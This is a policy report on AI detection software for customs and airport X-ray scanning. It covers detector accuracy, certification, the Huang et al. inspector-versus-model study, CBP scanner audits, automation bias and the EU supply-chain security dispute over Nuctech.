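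Weapons present a similar problem because they change. In February 2026, a project of the European Union's Global Threats programme published *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems*, a study of software that detects weapons in baggage and parcels. According to the study, customs and police now seize more gun parts relative to complete guns, and new manufacturing methods such as 3D printing produce weapons that look different in a scan. Such items rarely appear in baggage, so developers struggle to collect enough images of them. The study calls the software "data constrained" and identifies the shortage of images as the main obstacle to faster progress.

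The study recommends that the EU build a shared reference library of scans for training and testing, and that firearms trafficking experts help keep test standards up to date. The project behind the study develops detection tools and might benefit from such a library, but the experiments on unfamiliar scanners support the study's diagnosis. A shared library would also let buyers compare products on the same images, which the EU Global Threats programme says has been difficult to do independently.

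Laboratory work on baggage scanning, including *X-Adv* (2023), has also shown that physical objects can mislead detectors.

To learn whether such deception matters at a working port, an authorised team would have to run trials on the port's own scanner, with officers reading the images as usual, because an officer might still notice an object that misleads the software. Agencies could also re-examine contraband that the software missed but that they found through informants or dogs. If those loads contained nothing meant to deceive the software, ordinary misses would be the more urgent problem.

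### What suppliers reported in 2023

CASRA's survey shows that buyers could learn little from suppliers' own figures. It covered ten companies that offered shape-based software for airport checkpoints, although CASRA had to reuse two companies' answers from its previous report. Those that disclosed their results reported hit rates above 80% for almost all types of item, and often above 90%. Their false alarm rates ranged from almost 0% to 10% and averaged below 5%.

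Each company had used its own test items, so CASRA warned that the hit rates were not comparable. A supplier with a 95% hit rate on large, plainly visible guns might have worse software than one with 85% on harder items. The figures are also old, and the products have changed since.

Most suppliers said that their software needed no calibration after installation beyond the usual calibration of the scanner. CASRA took this to mean that the software can handle differences between scanners of the same model. The poor results on unfamiliar scanners don't contradict this, because they came from different models. A customs service that adds a new scanner model would be wrong to assume that the supplier's assurance covers it.

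### What European certification covers

European airports no longer have to rely on suppliers' figures alone. The European Commission (2023) included this software in an update of its aviation security rules, and the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, arranges common tests. According to older ECAC slides, a manufacturer applies, ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, and a management group reviews the centre's report before endorsing it. Equipment that meets the standard goes on a public list, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* leaves approval to each country's aviation security authority.

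In April 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that software from the scanner manufacturer Smiths Detection had met the current Standard 1 for use with one of the company's cabin baggage scanners. The approval includes alarm-only viewing. Another supplier, SeeTrue, describes the same arrangement for its software on two other scanners. On those scanners, the shape-based software looks for prohibited items and a separately certified system looks for explosives.

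A listing is very specific. The Smiths entry in the ECAC (2026) list names the scanner, the versions of the detection algorithm and even the part numbers of the trays. This precision makes sense because detectors can lose a lot of accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner. A listing is therefore poor evidence about any other combination of scanner and software.

Software changes often, and each new version raises the question of how much to retest. The Smiths entry has dates in April, May and July 2026. When Smiths changed the explosives detection system on the same scanner a few years earlier, a German test centre reviewed evidence the company provided, according to a letter from ECAC. Reviewing evidence is quicker than repeating a full test, but it relies more on the manufacturer. Standards also expire, and ECAC notes that EU countries may not use equipment that meets only an expired standard.

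The main limitation for a customs service is that the Smiths and SeeTrue listings concern 3D scans of cabin baggage and a defined set of prohibited items. They provide no evidence of how well the software detects cigarettes in a railway wagon or analyses flat images of a full container. The Smiths entry shows which standard the system meets but gives no hit rate or false alarm rate, so a port could not use it to calculate how many alarms would be correct. The listings also do not show how screeners behave once the software is in use.

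### Tests on cargo images

Researchers were testing neural networks on cargo scans by 2016. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using Deep Learning* (2016) covers the detection of cars hidden among other goods. The researchers aimed to keep false alarms low on cargo that merely resembled a car, and warned that operators might otherwise ignore the software. *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (2016) covers smaller and more dangerous items. It builds on earlier work on threat image projection, which inserts images of threats into container scans to train both people and software.

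There was already enough research on automated analysis of cargo X-rays in 2016 for a review, *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security*. However, no known public benchmark from 2025 or 2026 tests current detectors on cargo images. Results for baggage cannot substitute for cargo tests because the images and the contraband are too different.

Cani and colleagues attribute the lack of large public collections of security scans to the scans' sensitivity and to copyright. An open collection of cargo scans would help independent researchers check suppliers' claims, but smugglers could study it too. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the images private and letting an outside laboratory test the software on them.

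The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the hit rate. Lithuania scanned about 490 wagons and road vehicles a day in 2025, nearly all of them presumably harmless. If software raised no false alarms in about 3,300 such scans, roughly a week's traffic, Lithuanian Customs could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below 0.09%. Inspectors could open whatever the software flagged to check whether the alarms were false. Measuring the hit rate requires loads that the agency already knows contain contraband, and if contraband were as common as at the invented port, a week's traffic would include only three or four loads with any.

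## Records and audits of scanning in service

An inspection service opens few of the loads it scans, so unlike an experimenter, it seldom learns what was in them. Its records are mostly counts of scans, referrals and seizures. They come from officers working with real traffic, but they contain little about the loads that got through.

### Inspectors and a model on the same images

In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared airport inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 X-ray images of passengers' baggage. The images came from checkpoints at a hub airport, along with the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made there. The researchers, who work for an institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a Beijing company, then ran their own model on the stored images, and an expert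 screener judged which decisions had been right.

The expert counted 8,627 images that inspectors should have rejected, about one in four. That share is probably far higher than in freight. Most of the items were everyday objects. Power banks made up 82% of what the inspectors rejected, while knives, tools, mercury and other rare items made up less than 2%.

The inspectors wrongly cleared 840 of the 8,627 images and the model wrongly cleared 339, so their hit rates were 90.3% and 96.1%. But the model also wrongly rejected 4,952 harmless images (a false alarm rate of 19.7%), compared with 1,224 (4.9%) for the inspectors. The inspectors had higher sensitivity, with a d′ of 3.0 against 2.6, but the two are about level if the false alarm term gets half the weight, as Sterchi and colleagues' correction requires. The model therefore found more contraband mainly because it raised alarms more readily.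 At the invented port, where 1 load in 1,000 contains contraband, only about 1 in 200 of its alarms would be correct.

The inspectors never saw the model's results, so the study contains no evidence of how they would behave with an aid. But their recorded decisions make it possible to calculate what each way of dividing the work would have produced:

| Rule | Known contraband images rejected (of 8,627) | Harmless images rejected (of 25,192) | Images that people read |
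|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 7,787 | 1,224 | 33,819 |
| Model alone | 8,288 | 4,952 | none |
| Model's rejections stand, inspectors read the rest | 8,627 | 5,697 | 20,579 |
| Alarm-only viewing, inspectors can cancel | 7,448 | 479 | 13,240 |

The last row differs from the published result. Huang and colleagues report a hit rate of 96.1% for alarm-only viewing, the same as for the model alone, but this assumes that inspectors would have confirmed every correct alarm, including those on the 840 images they had in fact cleared. For false alarms, the calculation uses the inspectors' real decisions, so it counts 4,473 false alarms as cancelled but no correct ones. Using the real decisions for both kinds of alarm gives a hit rate of 86.3%, lower than either the inspectors or the model achieved alone. The probability calculation for the invented port gave the same ordering.

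The true figure would probably lie between the two. An inspector who sees an alarm may look again at a bag that would otherwise have passed. But in the experiments with imperfect aids, screeners dismissed many correct alarms.

Huang and colleagues also calculated the time savings in the study rather than measuring them. They multiplied the number of images left for people by 21.2 seconds, the inspectors' average for all images. Inspectors who saw only flagged bags might take longer on each one, because few would be obviously harmless.

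### Images that both cleared

The inspectors and the model both cleared 19,495 images, more than half of the total. Huang and colleagues count all of these as correctly cleared. Their published results have a category for each of the other combinations of right and wrong decisions, but none for contraband that both missed. The expert reviewed images in the collection, but Huang and colleagues do not state clearly whether those included images that both had cleared.

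It would be surprising if the 19,495 images contained no contraband, because the inspectors would have had to find practically every rare item that the model overlooked while missing about 10% of the common ones that it found. If they missed the same share of both, about 38 images with contraband would have passed both the inspectors and the model. The number would be higher if the two tended to miss the same items. The model recognised only the common kinds of item, and its listed detections include no knives or tools, so a knife that an inspector overlooked would probably have passed the model too.

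The study's most striking result is a hit rate of 100% when inspectors read every image that the model clears. The calculation had to produce 100% because it had no category for contraband that both the inspectors and the model missed. If 1 in 50 of the images that both cleared contained contraband, the combined hit rate would be 95.7%, and the separate rates would fall to about 86% for the inspectors and 92% for the model.

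Overreliance produces joint misses, because an officer who assumes a load is harmless whenever the software raises no alert stops finding what the software misses. When a review treats agreement between the two as proof, the software looks more accurate the more officers rely on it. If the inspectors had simply copied the model, all 339 of its misses would have become joint misses, and such a review would have recorded no misses and given both a hit rate of 100%.

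Huang and colleagues recommend that inspectors view only the scans the model flags in places with heavy traffic, such as parcel centres and rush-hour subways. They warn that this may make inspectors less vigilant and too dependent on the model, especially for rare contraband. For border checkpoints, they recommend that people check the scans the model clears.

### Scanners without enough readers

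The most detailed public audit of vehicle scanning is the Government Accountability Office's September 2025 report on US land crossings. In *Border Security*, Benedict (2026) presented its main findings to a House subcommittee the following January. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) raised the share of passenger vehicles it scanned at the southwest border from 2% to 8%, and the share of commercial vehicles from 16% to 27%.

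CBP had placed scanners ahead of the inspection booths in four of its field offices, and officials in all four told GAO that they did not always have enough staff to use them fully. One crossing had received no additional officers to read the new images, and some of its truck scanners were idle when the auditors visited. CBP is considering moving image reading to regional command centres, where staff assigned to a quiet crossing could help read images from a busy one.

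These interviews are direct evidence that a shortage of image readers can limit how many vehicles are scanned, although GAO cautions that the crossings it visited do not represent all crossings. They are not evidence that officers read images carelessly. A manager who is short of readers can switch off a scanner or ask the remaining staff to read faster. If the scanner is off, vehicles pass unscanned, but staff know this and an auditor can easily see it. Hurried reading leaves no trace unless the system records how long each image was open.

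Breakdowns also took scanners out of use. In fiscal year 2024, CBP wanted each large scanner to be available 95% of the time, not counting preventive maintenance, but only 51% met that target. Average availability was 90%, or about 36 days a year out of service. These figures include scanners at seaports and Border Patrol checkpoints. CBP added penalties for poor availability to its maintenance contracts in September 2024.

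Only 52 of the 153 scanners that CBP planned for land crossings were fully operational in February 2025, and CBP did not expect to finish the rest until December 2029. Construction was one cause of the delay. In 2020, CBP estimated that installing each truck portal would cost $1.3 million, but by 2023 the suppliers' estimates averaged $4.1 million.

The reading workload will grow as these scanners start operating. CBP expects the planned systems to let it scan up to 40% of passenger vehicles and 70% of commercial vehicles at the southwest border. About 76 million passenger vehicles crossed that border in fiscal year 2024, based on GAO's traffic figures. Scanning 40% of them would produce about 84,000 images a day, compared with about 17,000 at the 2024 scanning rate. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 700 hours of work a day.

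CBP has three key performance measures for its scanning programme, all dating from 2015, but reports results for only one, the availability of the equipment. The second requires officers to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but CBP has not clearly defined high risk. The third requires CBP to "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted cargo and mail, and officials told GAO that they did not know what this meant. CBP agreed to define both. Even with those definitions, none of the three would measure the share of contraband that officers detect in the images, so CBP could meet all of them even if officers missed most of it.

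### Referrals and seizures

In fiscal year 2024, scans ahead of the booths led officers to refer almost 28,000 passenger vehicles and more than 15,000 commercial vehicles for further inspection. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the same kinds of scanner were involved in 48 seizures from passenger vehicles and 34 from commercial vehicles. That is about 43,000 referrals and 82 seizures, or more than 500 referrals per seizure.

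This ratio is rough. The two periods overlap by about five months, and CBP was installing scanners throughout. The listed seizures include only drugs and cash, but a referral can also lead officers to hidden people or other contraband. Still, these problems would have to be very large to turn 1 in 500 into a high success rate.

A low success rate wastes more work when each referral takes longer to check. A check with a dog or a density meter may take minutes, while unloading a truck takes far longer. Finds also vary in value. The truck seizures averaged about 276 kilograms of drugs and the passenger vehicle seizures about 23, so counting seizures alone would undervalue the truck scanners.

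How seldom the scans led to a find may matter more for overreliance. An 8% scanning rate means about 6 million scans of passenger vehicles in fiscal year 2024, some of them made after the booth. The scanners ahead of the booths led to 48 seizures in a year, so officers found drugs or cash in roughly 1 scan in 100,000. An officer who read 500 images a shift would take part in such a find about once in 200 shifts. Such finds are much rarer than in any of the laboratory studies of rare threats, and rarer than at the invented port. The vehicles may have contained more contraband than officers found, but officers get no practice in recognising contraband that goes undiscovered.

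### Why seizures cannot reveal misses

A seizure count depends on how much contraband arrives, what share of loads officers inspect and how often they find the contraband in those loads. If officers inspect every load and make 90 seizures, they may have caught 90% of 100 smuggling attempts or 9% of 1,000. If officers started to trust their software too much, seizures would fall, and a manager could mistake the fall for successful deterrence.

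CBP's seizure figures are hard to interpret. According to the scanning plan that GAO cites, more than 90% of drug seizures in fiscal years 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2% of passenger vehicles, which officers had already picked out for further inspection. The officers may have chosen extremely well, or they may have found drugs mainly in these vehicles because they scanned hardly any others.

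Scanning vehicles before they reach the booth should help decide between the two explanations, because it includes cars that nobody suspects. Those scans have led to few seizures, which fits the first explanation, that unsuspected cars seldom carry drugs. It also fits a third, that officers miss the drugs in the images. To tell these apart, CBP would have to search some of the vehicles whose images it had cleared.

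The port of Antwerp presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Customs seized a record 116 tonnes of cocaine there in 2023 but 44 in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Port of Antwerp*. Less cocaine may have arrived, or officers may have missed more of it. Traffickers were also reportedly moving to smaller ports, such as Vlissingen in the Netherlands. Kristian Vanderwaeren, head of Belgian customs, acknowledged this possibility and called for more scanning at all terminals even if seizures were falling. In June 2026, the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Eerste Stand-van-zakenbrief Douane 2026* also described criminals adapting quickly and Dutch customs stepping up its work at smaller seaports.

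Estimates exist of the share of cocaine that gets through, but they don't measure scanning. De Tijd's *Douane wil elke container in Antwerpen screenen* (2019) reported an estimate that Antwerp's seizures, then about 50 tonnes a year, were 10% of the cocaine shipped. EIPA's *Tech force against drugs*, which describes a Belgian customs project that began deploying scanners in December 2023, also mentions estimates of 10%. If both estimates were right, shipments grew almost exactly in step with seizures, from about 500 tonnes to more than 1,000. It seems more likely that 10% is a rule of thumb, and it can't show whether officers or their software improved.

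A service can learn about some of its misses from contraband that police find after customs has released the load, if somebody connects the find with the original scan. GAO found in a separate review that CBP does not collect complete data of a related kind, on security incidents involving companies in its trusted-trader programme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism. Later finds are also a biased sample because they exclude contraband that nobody caught. Random searches and covert tests with planted items give better estimates because the service chooses the loads itself.

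### Laws and targets for scanning more

Under a 2007 provision of the U.S. Code, *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, no container loaded on a ship abroad may enter the United States unless imaging and radiation-detection equipment scanned it before loading. The deadline was July 2012, but the Secretary of Homeland Security can postpone it for two years at a time for any port where at least two of six conditions apply. These include the available scanners raising too many false alarms, slowing trade significantly or lacking an adequate automatic warning of suspicious cargo.

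In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security first postponed the requirement to scan every US-bound container overseas. Secretary Janet Napolitano told Congress that the rule would harm trade and that foreign ports lacked the space, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. By 2016 the department had postponed it for the third time, as FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect* reported. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that compliance would cost between $12 billion and $32 billion over ten years, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning*. The requirement is still law, and so is the power to postpone it. A separate provision requires officers to scan or search every container identified as high-risk before it leaves an American seaport.

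In 2018, Congress told the department to invite proposals for better scanning technology at least every five years and to judge them by measures that include false positives, processing delays and effects on the supply chain. The law does not list missed threats among these measures, so a supplier could do well on all three named measures with software that rarely raised an alarm.

The Securing America's Ports Act of 2021 required CBP only to produce a plan for scanning all vehicles and rail freight at land crossings by 2027. CBP estimated that it would need 434 new scanners, nearly three times as many as it has ordered. Its plan also leaves out nine southwest border crossings that handle 38% of that border's passenger vehicles, including the busiest, San Ysidro in California. At three of the busiest crossings, CBP has not worked out where to put the scanners.

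Belgium's targets for Antwerp are just as far above past practice. In 2019, customs scanned about 35,000 containers a year, around 1% of the traffic. De Tijd reported that scanning more would have slowed the port considerably, because trucks had to take containers out of the terminals to reach the scanners. In 2023, customs scanned 36,127. The finance ministry then set a target of 50,000 for 2024 and eventually 350,000 to 400,000 high-risk containers a year, according to FOD Financiën's *Officiële Inhuldiging van drie nieuwe mobiele douanescanners in Haven van Antwerpen* (2024). Mobile scanners at the docks remove the detour. In July 2026, the government also approved replacements for the fixed scanning tunnels at Antwerp and Zeebrugge, which are worn out after about 20 years, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Overheidsopdracht voor de Algemene Administratie van de Douane en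 Accijnzen* (2026).

Reading 350,000 images a year would be manageable, at about 960 a day, or 16 hours of work at one minute each. Handling the alarms would be harder. At the invented port's false alarm rate of 5%, Antwerp's readers or software would wrongly flag about 17,500 containers a year, up from about 1,800 at the 2023 volume. If the port could not open that many, customs would have to act on fewer alarms, and whoever decided which ones to follow up would be under pressure to dismiss alarms.

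Dutch customs sets a target number of checks instead of a percentage of containers to scan. Douane Nederland's *Jaarrapportage Douane 2025* reports 391,897 checks on freight, courier and postal shipments, just short of the planned 397,000. That year, e-commerce generated 814 million declaration lines, each describing one kind of goods. Even if every check had been on e-commerce, customs would have made only about one check for every 2,000 lines. The Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that customs cannot control this flow at its present size.

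### Software for the growing number of images

Customs services now cite the volume of scanner images as a reason to buy AI. CBP's scanners produce tens of thousands of images a day, a volume that "can be overwhelming for human operators", according to an April 2026 notice quoted in Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026). In the notice, CBP asked companies for information about software that could find anomalies and contraband, detect altered vehicles and compare images with cargo manifests, but it wants officers to keep making the decisions.

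CBP wants to shorten the average examination while scanning more vehicles, according to MeriTalk's *CBP seeks AI/ML tools to speed border image analysis*. The software could mark suspicious areas and give each image a risk score, much as DIRVA does in Lithuania. Officers working under time limits could then stop looking at images with low scores, especially if CBP uses the time saved to scan more vehicles.

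In 2023, CBP awarded three contracts for anomaly detection algorithms and one for an independent review. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that CBP was working with the suppliers to train the algorithms and move them from testing to operational readiness. One stated goal was to reduce the time officers spend on low-risk trade and travel. This makes sense if the software identifies low-risk loads correctly, but a miss is hardest to discover in the loads it labels low-risk.

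Belgian customs already uses AI models to help pick out containers with drugs, according to EIPA, and stores scans in a central system to develop better models. Douane Nederland tried AI on scan images in 2025 and planned to put the models into regular use in 2026. In Britain, Border Force wants to automate anomaly detection for freight at seaports because reading images by hand is slow and prone to error, according to the government case study *Increasing automated detection capabilities at the UK border*. Border Force expects automation to let it process more goods and to free officers for other work.

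### Records that could reveal automation bias

None of these records can show how common automation bias is. The inspectors in Huang and colleagues' study worked without the model. The American figures date from when CBP's anomaly detection software was still under development, so the referrals and seizures mostly reflect people reading images themselves. The staff shortages are only a reason to expect overreliance once the software arrives.

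To measure overreliance, a service would have to record what the software showed before the officer decided, what the officer then did and how long the image was open. It would also have to find out the contents of some unflagged loads. Even then, as in the baggage experiments, it could not tell whether officers made errors because they relied too much on the software or because the images were hard to read, unless other officers read the same images without the software's results.

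CBP's older scanners cannot supply even the first part of such a log. According to GAO, each manufacturer has its own viewing program, and the systems cannot attach an officer's decision to the scan. CBP wants a common viewer that would remove this limitation and let officers read images from any large scanner at one terminal. It has pursued the idea since at least 2017, and its first call for bids closed in January 2025. CBP can compare how officers read images before and after the new algorithms arrive only if the viewer comes first, because otherwise it will have no record of their unaided work.

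## Security assessments of scanners as networked equipment

The common viewer that CBP wants would require connecting scanners that now work separately. Connected scanners give an agency better records and let crossings share image readers, but they also give outsiders more ways to reach the equipment and its data.

### From single machine to network

A stand-alone scanner sends its images to a nearby workstation, where an officer reads them. Tampering with it requires getting into the site or involving someone who works there. Each additional connection gives attackers another possible way in.

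Many agencies start with a central image server, like the one in Belgium. The server stores past scans for training detection software and investigating misses. An intruder could copy scans that show how customs inspects freight, delete them, or alter the scans used to train the software.

A connection to customs data lets software match each load with its declaration, as DIRVA does in Lithuania. The connection also makes the scanner a possible way into the customs network. An intruder who could read inspection orders might learn which loads nobody intends to examine.

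Remote maintenance lets the manufacturer's technicians diagnose faults and install updates without travelling to the border. To allow this, the agency has to give people outside its staff access to the system that produces the images and alarms.

Central reading rooms, like the one at Lithuanian customs headquarters, depend on the network throughout the day. If the connection fails, border posts lose access to the analysts who read their scans. These analysts also see only what arrives on their screens, so they are probably less likely than an officer beside the truck to notice a problem with the equipment.

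### The EU risk assessment

The NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment Detection Equipment* (2026), dated 30 January, assesses these risks for X-ray scanners, radiation monitors, number plate readers and airport screening machines. The group consists of representatives of the member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and it worked with customs and aviation security experts. The assessment is advisory, and the Commission offers it for download with its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), a guide to the risks of buying information and communications technology.

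National experts first identified the most relevant risks, then rated the impact and likelihood of each and gave their reasons. A workshop and further discussions followed. Multiplying impact by likelihood produced this ranking:

| Rank | Risk | What the experts added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on one or a few manufacturers | Makes all the other risks worse |
| 2 | Authorised access for installation and maintenance | Much likelier to lead to harm than a break-in |
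| 3 | Malware | Some thought it unlikely while scanners stand alone |
| 4 | Technical failure, including faulty updates | Depends heavily on the three risks above |
| 5 | Unauthorised digital access through the equipment | Impact rises sharply once scanners are connected |
| 6 | Surveillance of systems and premises | Has happened, but relatively unlikely |
| 7 | Unauthorised physical access | As harmful as misused maintenance access, but less likely |
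| 8 | Lack of access control | More likely at ports |
| 9 | Weather and natural disasters | Very unlikely, apart from heavy rain and temperature problems |
| 10 | Attacks that put equipment out of service | Officers can fall back on manual inspection |
| 11 | Many hardware and software versions in use | Can hide flaws and make performance unpredictable |
| 12 | Failure in a connected network | Staff can disconnect the scanner |
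| 13 | Untrained staff | Moderate impact, and very unlikely where scanners stand alone |

The group published no scores, so it is unclear how far the first risk is ahead of the second. Its conclusions list dependence, malware, maintenance access and unauthorised digital access as the highest risks but omit technical failure, which ranks fourth. That omission could lead readers to think more about sabotage and less about ordinary faults than the experts' ranking supports.

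The experts considered nearly all the risks unlikely. Because they had trouble finding objective evidence of incidents, they judged likelihood mostly by the safeguards already in place. The ranking therefore reflects structured expert opinion, some of it from the administrations whose safeguards were under review, and doesn't measure how often anyone attacks a scanner.

Most customs scanners were still not connected to a network, which was one of the most effective safeguards. But the experts agreed that isolation makes the equipment much less useful for detection, and customs services are trying to end it. A planned EU Customs Data Hub would link customs systems across the Union. The experts expect the impact of the risks to rise significantly once scanners join such a network, so the low ratings may not last.

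The NIS Cooperation Group left risks specific to AI for a possible separate assessment. None of its 13 scenarios covers an officer who operates the scanner correctly but trusts a wrong result. The closest scenario involves untrained staff, and the experts mainly expected it to damage hardware. Its last-place ranking is therefore weak evidence about the risk of overreliance, which affected trained professionals in the baggage experiments.

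### Manufacturers and maintenance

A few manufacturers, mostly from outside the EU, dominate the market for detection equipment. EU research money has helped start-ups develop new technology, but the leading companies soon bought those start-ups. Customs services have waited a long time for equipment and spare parts. A buyer with few alternatives may have to accept a supplier it distrusts. If many border posts use the same product, a flaw in it exposes all of them.

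Buying from several manufacturers reduces this dependence but creates the eleventh-ranked problem, a mix of hardware and software versions that staff have to maintain and test separately. Scanners already save images in different file types, which complicates a shared network. Detection software can also lose accuracy on an unfamiliar scanner model. An agency that diversifies therefore needs a larger testing programme.

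No customs administration in the 27 EU member states can repair and maintain its own equipment, according to the NIS Cooperation Group. Remote maintenance is the norm, with a few exceptions. Some experts reported that their services did not vet everyone with access to the equipment, and at least one country lacked access records.

The experts said that maintenance always follows the "four-eye principle", under which a second person checks the work. This is hard to reconcile with the group's other findings that only a limited number of countries have their own officials supervise access, and that suppliers have unsupervised remote access in many administrations. These specific admissions are more convincing than the general assurance, since officials have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own procedures.

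Supervising technicians is also less effective if the supervisor can't tell what they have changed. One member state reported that its equipment worked as a "black box", which made it difficult to design protection against hidden access. Manufacturers own the software and control its updates, so a customs service may be able to confirm that an update was installed without knowing everything it changed.

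Security measures can also cause failures. In one member state, antivirus software seriously disrupted the equipment and temporarily put it out of service. Delaying updates avoids some faults but leaves known weaknesses unpatched for longer. The group's recommendations include stricter maintenance, common security protocols, security requirements in tenders and more joint purchasing, but they are too general to show which measures would work best.

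### Suspicion, demonstrated flaws and known misuse

Public discussion of scanner security often mixes three kinds of claim. A government may suspect that a supplier could misuse its access. A researcher may demonstrate a flaw that an attacker could use. An investigator may establish that somebody interfered with a scanner. Each claim needs different evidence, and proving one does not prove the next.

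Much of the case against particular suppliers is suspicion, which can be reasonable because a government choosing equipment it will use for many years can't wait for proof of sabotage. It can consider who controls the supplier, what access the supplier will have and how much harm that access could do. But outsiders can't check a conclusion that rests on secret intelligence.

The demonstrated flaws the NIS Cooperation Group describes were in biometric readers, which control access to restricted areas. Experts were still evaluating these flaws when the group wrote its assessment. The flaws show that security equipment can weaken the network it is meant to protect, but they are not evidence about the quality of cargo scanners. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in some older airport scanners in published tests.

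The group reports more conventional misuse, in which criminal organisations watched customs premises and, in two cases, intruders got in to recover drugs that customs had seized. It reports no case in which someone altered a scan or suppressed an alarm. Smugglers have broken into port computer systems, but that is different from tampering with a scanner.

The lack of known tampering is only weakly reassuring, because a load would look harmless if someone had suppressed the alarm, and a service without access records would have little to investigate. But the lack of evidence is not a sign of hidden attacks either, since smugglers have options that don't require access to the scanner's network, such as bribing an officer or using physical objects that mislead detection models.

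### The dispute over high-risk suppliers

The main dispute in Europe concerns Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer of scanners for ports, airports and border crossings. Its parent company belongs to a group controlled by the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation, according to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026).

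Lithuania banned Nuctech in 2021 over national security concerns, according to Ratopati's *EU probes Chinese airport scanner firm over subsidies*. The NIS Cooperation Group, without naming a company, reports that an intelligence agency had warned of political influence and loss of control over infrastructure, but the detailed reasons are secret.

The group, citing a Council of State judgment of May 2023, says Belgium's finance ministry excluded a company from a tender for customs detection equipment on the advice of the national security agency. The company was probably Nuctech, since Belgium had warned in 2021 that Nuctech's scanners posed an espionage risk, as the Egmont Institute's *Europe's Long March on Chinese Subsidies* notes.

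The Belgian agency objected to depending on a powerful foreign state that seemed increasingly willing to use economic matters for political ends. Belgian customs already had scanners from the same company, but they were not connected to each other or to a central system. The new ones would have joined a network that customs was building, which made the risk particularly high. The decision therefore depended on how customs would use the equipment as well as who made it. The public account mentions no flaw in the scanners themselves.

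Other countries buy from suppliers that Belgium or Lithuania would exclude. Some have struggled to exclude a supplier from a tender despite indications of high risk, and have faced legal disputes over it. As long as each country runs its own scanners, it bears most of the consequences of its choice. In a shared EU network, a cautious country would also be exposed to other countries' choices.

Excluding a supplier also has a drawback for security, because it leaves fewer companies in a market where dependence on a few manufacturers is already the highest-ranked risk. Exclusion makes most sense where the agency can buy comparable equipment elsewhere and the supplier would otherwise have deep access to the network. It is harder to justify for an isolated scanner under close supervision.

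Nuctech's public reply addresses a separate investigation into subsidies. In its statement, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese firm Nuctech, China business chamber criticize "unfair" EU foreign subsidy probes* (2025), the company says it has "always operated independently" and complies strictly with the law wherever it does business. This does not settle the concern behind the exclusions, because even a company that runs its daily business independently could come under pressure from its government. However, state ownership does not show that such pressure has occurred.

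The European Commission inspected Nuctech's offices in Poland and the Netherlands in April 2024 and opened an in-depth investigation in December 2025. It suspects that Chinese grants, tax breaks and cheap loans helped the company offer lower prices and win more tenders. The Egmont Institute stresses that the inspections had nothing to do with security. A finding of unfair subsidies could help explain how customs services came to depend on one supplier, but it would not show that its scanners were unsafe.

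Nuctech asked the EU courts to suspend the Commission's demands, arguing that it could face penalties in China. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech*, the Court of Justice found that the feared harm was either financial or too uncertain to justify urgent relief. Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as “Unjustified”* (2026) reports that in May 2026 China's justice ministry declared the Commission's investigative measures unjustified. No final decision is known as of early December 2026.

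The EU is also negotiating wider rules on risky suppliers. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act under which the EU could restrict such suppliers' access to public contracts, EU programmes and security certification, according to Agence Europe's *With revision of Cybersecurity Act, EU is taking a step forward*. The Commission argues that supply chain security involves dependence and foreign interference as well as a product's technical security, so a scanner could pass every technical test and still come from a supplier that the EU considers risky.

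The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade objects that the EU's draft goes beyond what security requires and conflicts with world trade rules. It wants the EU to judge products by performance and drop provisions aimed at particular countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026). Performance tests would treat suppliers equally, but a test before purchase can't show what a later update will do.

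In late November 2026, member states reportedly dropped the part of the draft that would have let the EU designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared Chinese retaliation (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks*). The EU could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat and suggested it could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence.

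Under the Commission's original text, the Commission or at least three member states could request a coordinated risk assessment of a supply chain, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The text also sets a deadline of up to 36 months for removing high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of mobile phone networks, but this does not cover customs scanners. While the revision remains a draft and the scanner assessment is only advisory, national governments largely decide which scanners to buy.

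### A false "clear" and a trusting officer

A faulty update could suppress the same alarms as sabotage, so a customs service can prepare for a failing scanner without deciding which suppliers to trust. The effect of losing those alarms depends heavily on how officers use the software.

When a scanner wrongly clears a load, no alarm prompts anyone to look, and the record shows an ordinary release.

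Suppose a fault at the invented port suppresses every correct alarm but leaves the false ones. As before, a careful officer finds 80% of the contraband the software misses, and one who only glances at unflagged loads finds 40%. The share of contraband that the port finds would change as follows:

| Arrangement | Software working | Correct alarms missing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful officer reads every image | 98% | 80% |
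| Officer glances at unflagged loads | 94% | 40% |
| Software's verdict stands | 90% | 0% |
| Alarm-only viewing, officer can cancel | 72% | 0% |

The careful officer and the one who glances differ by only four percentage points while the software works, but by 40 once the fault appears. Until then, a manager might see little reason to pay for careful reading.

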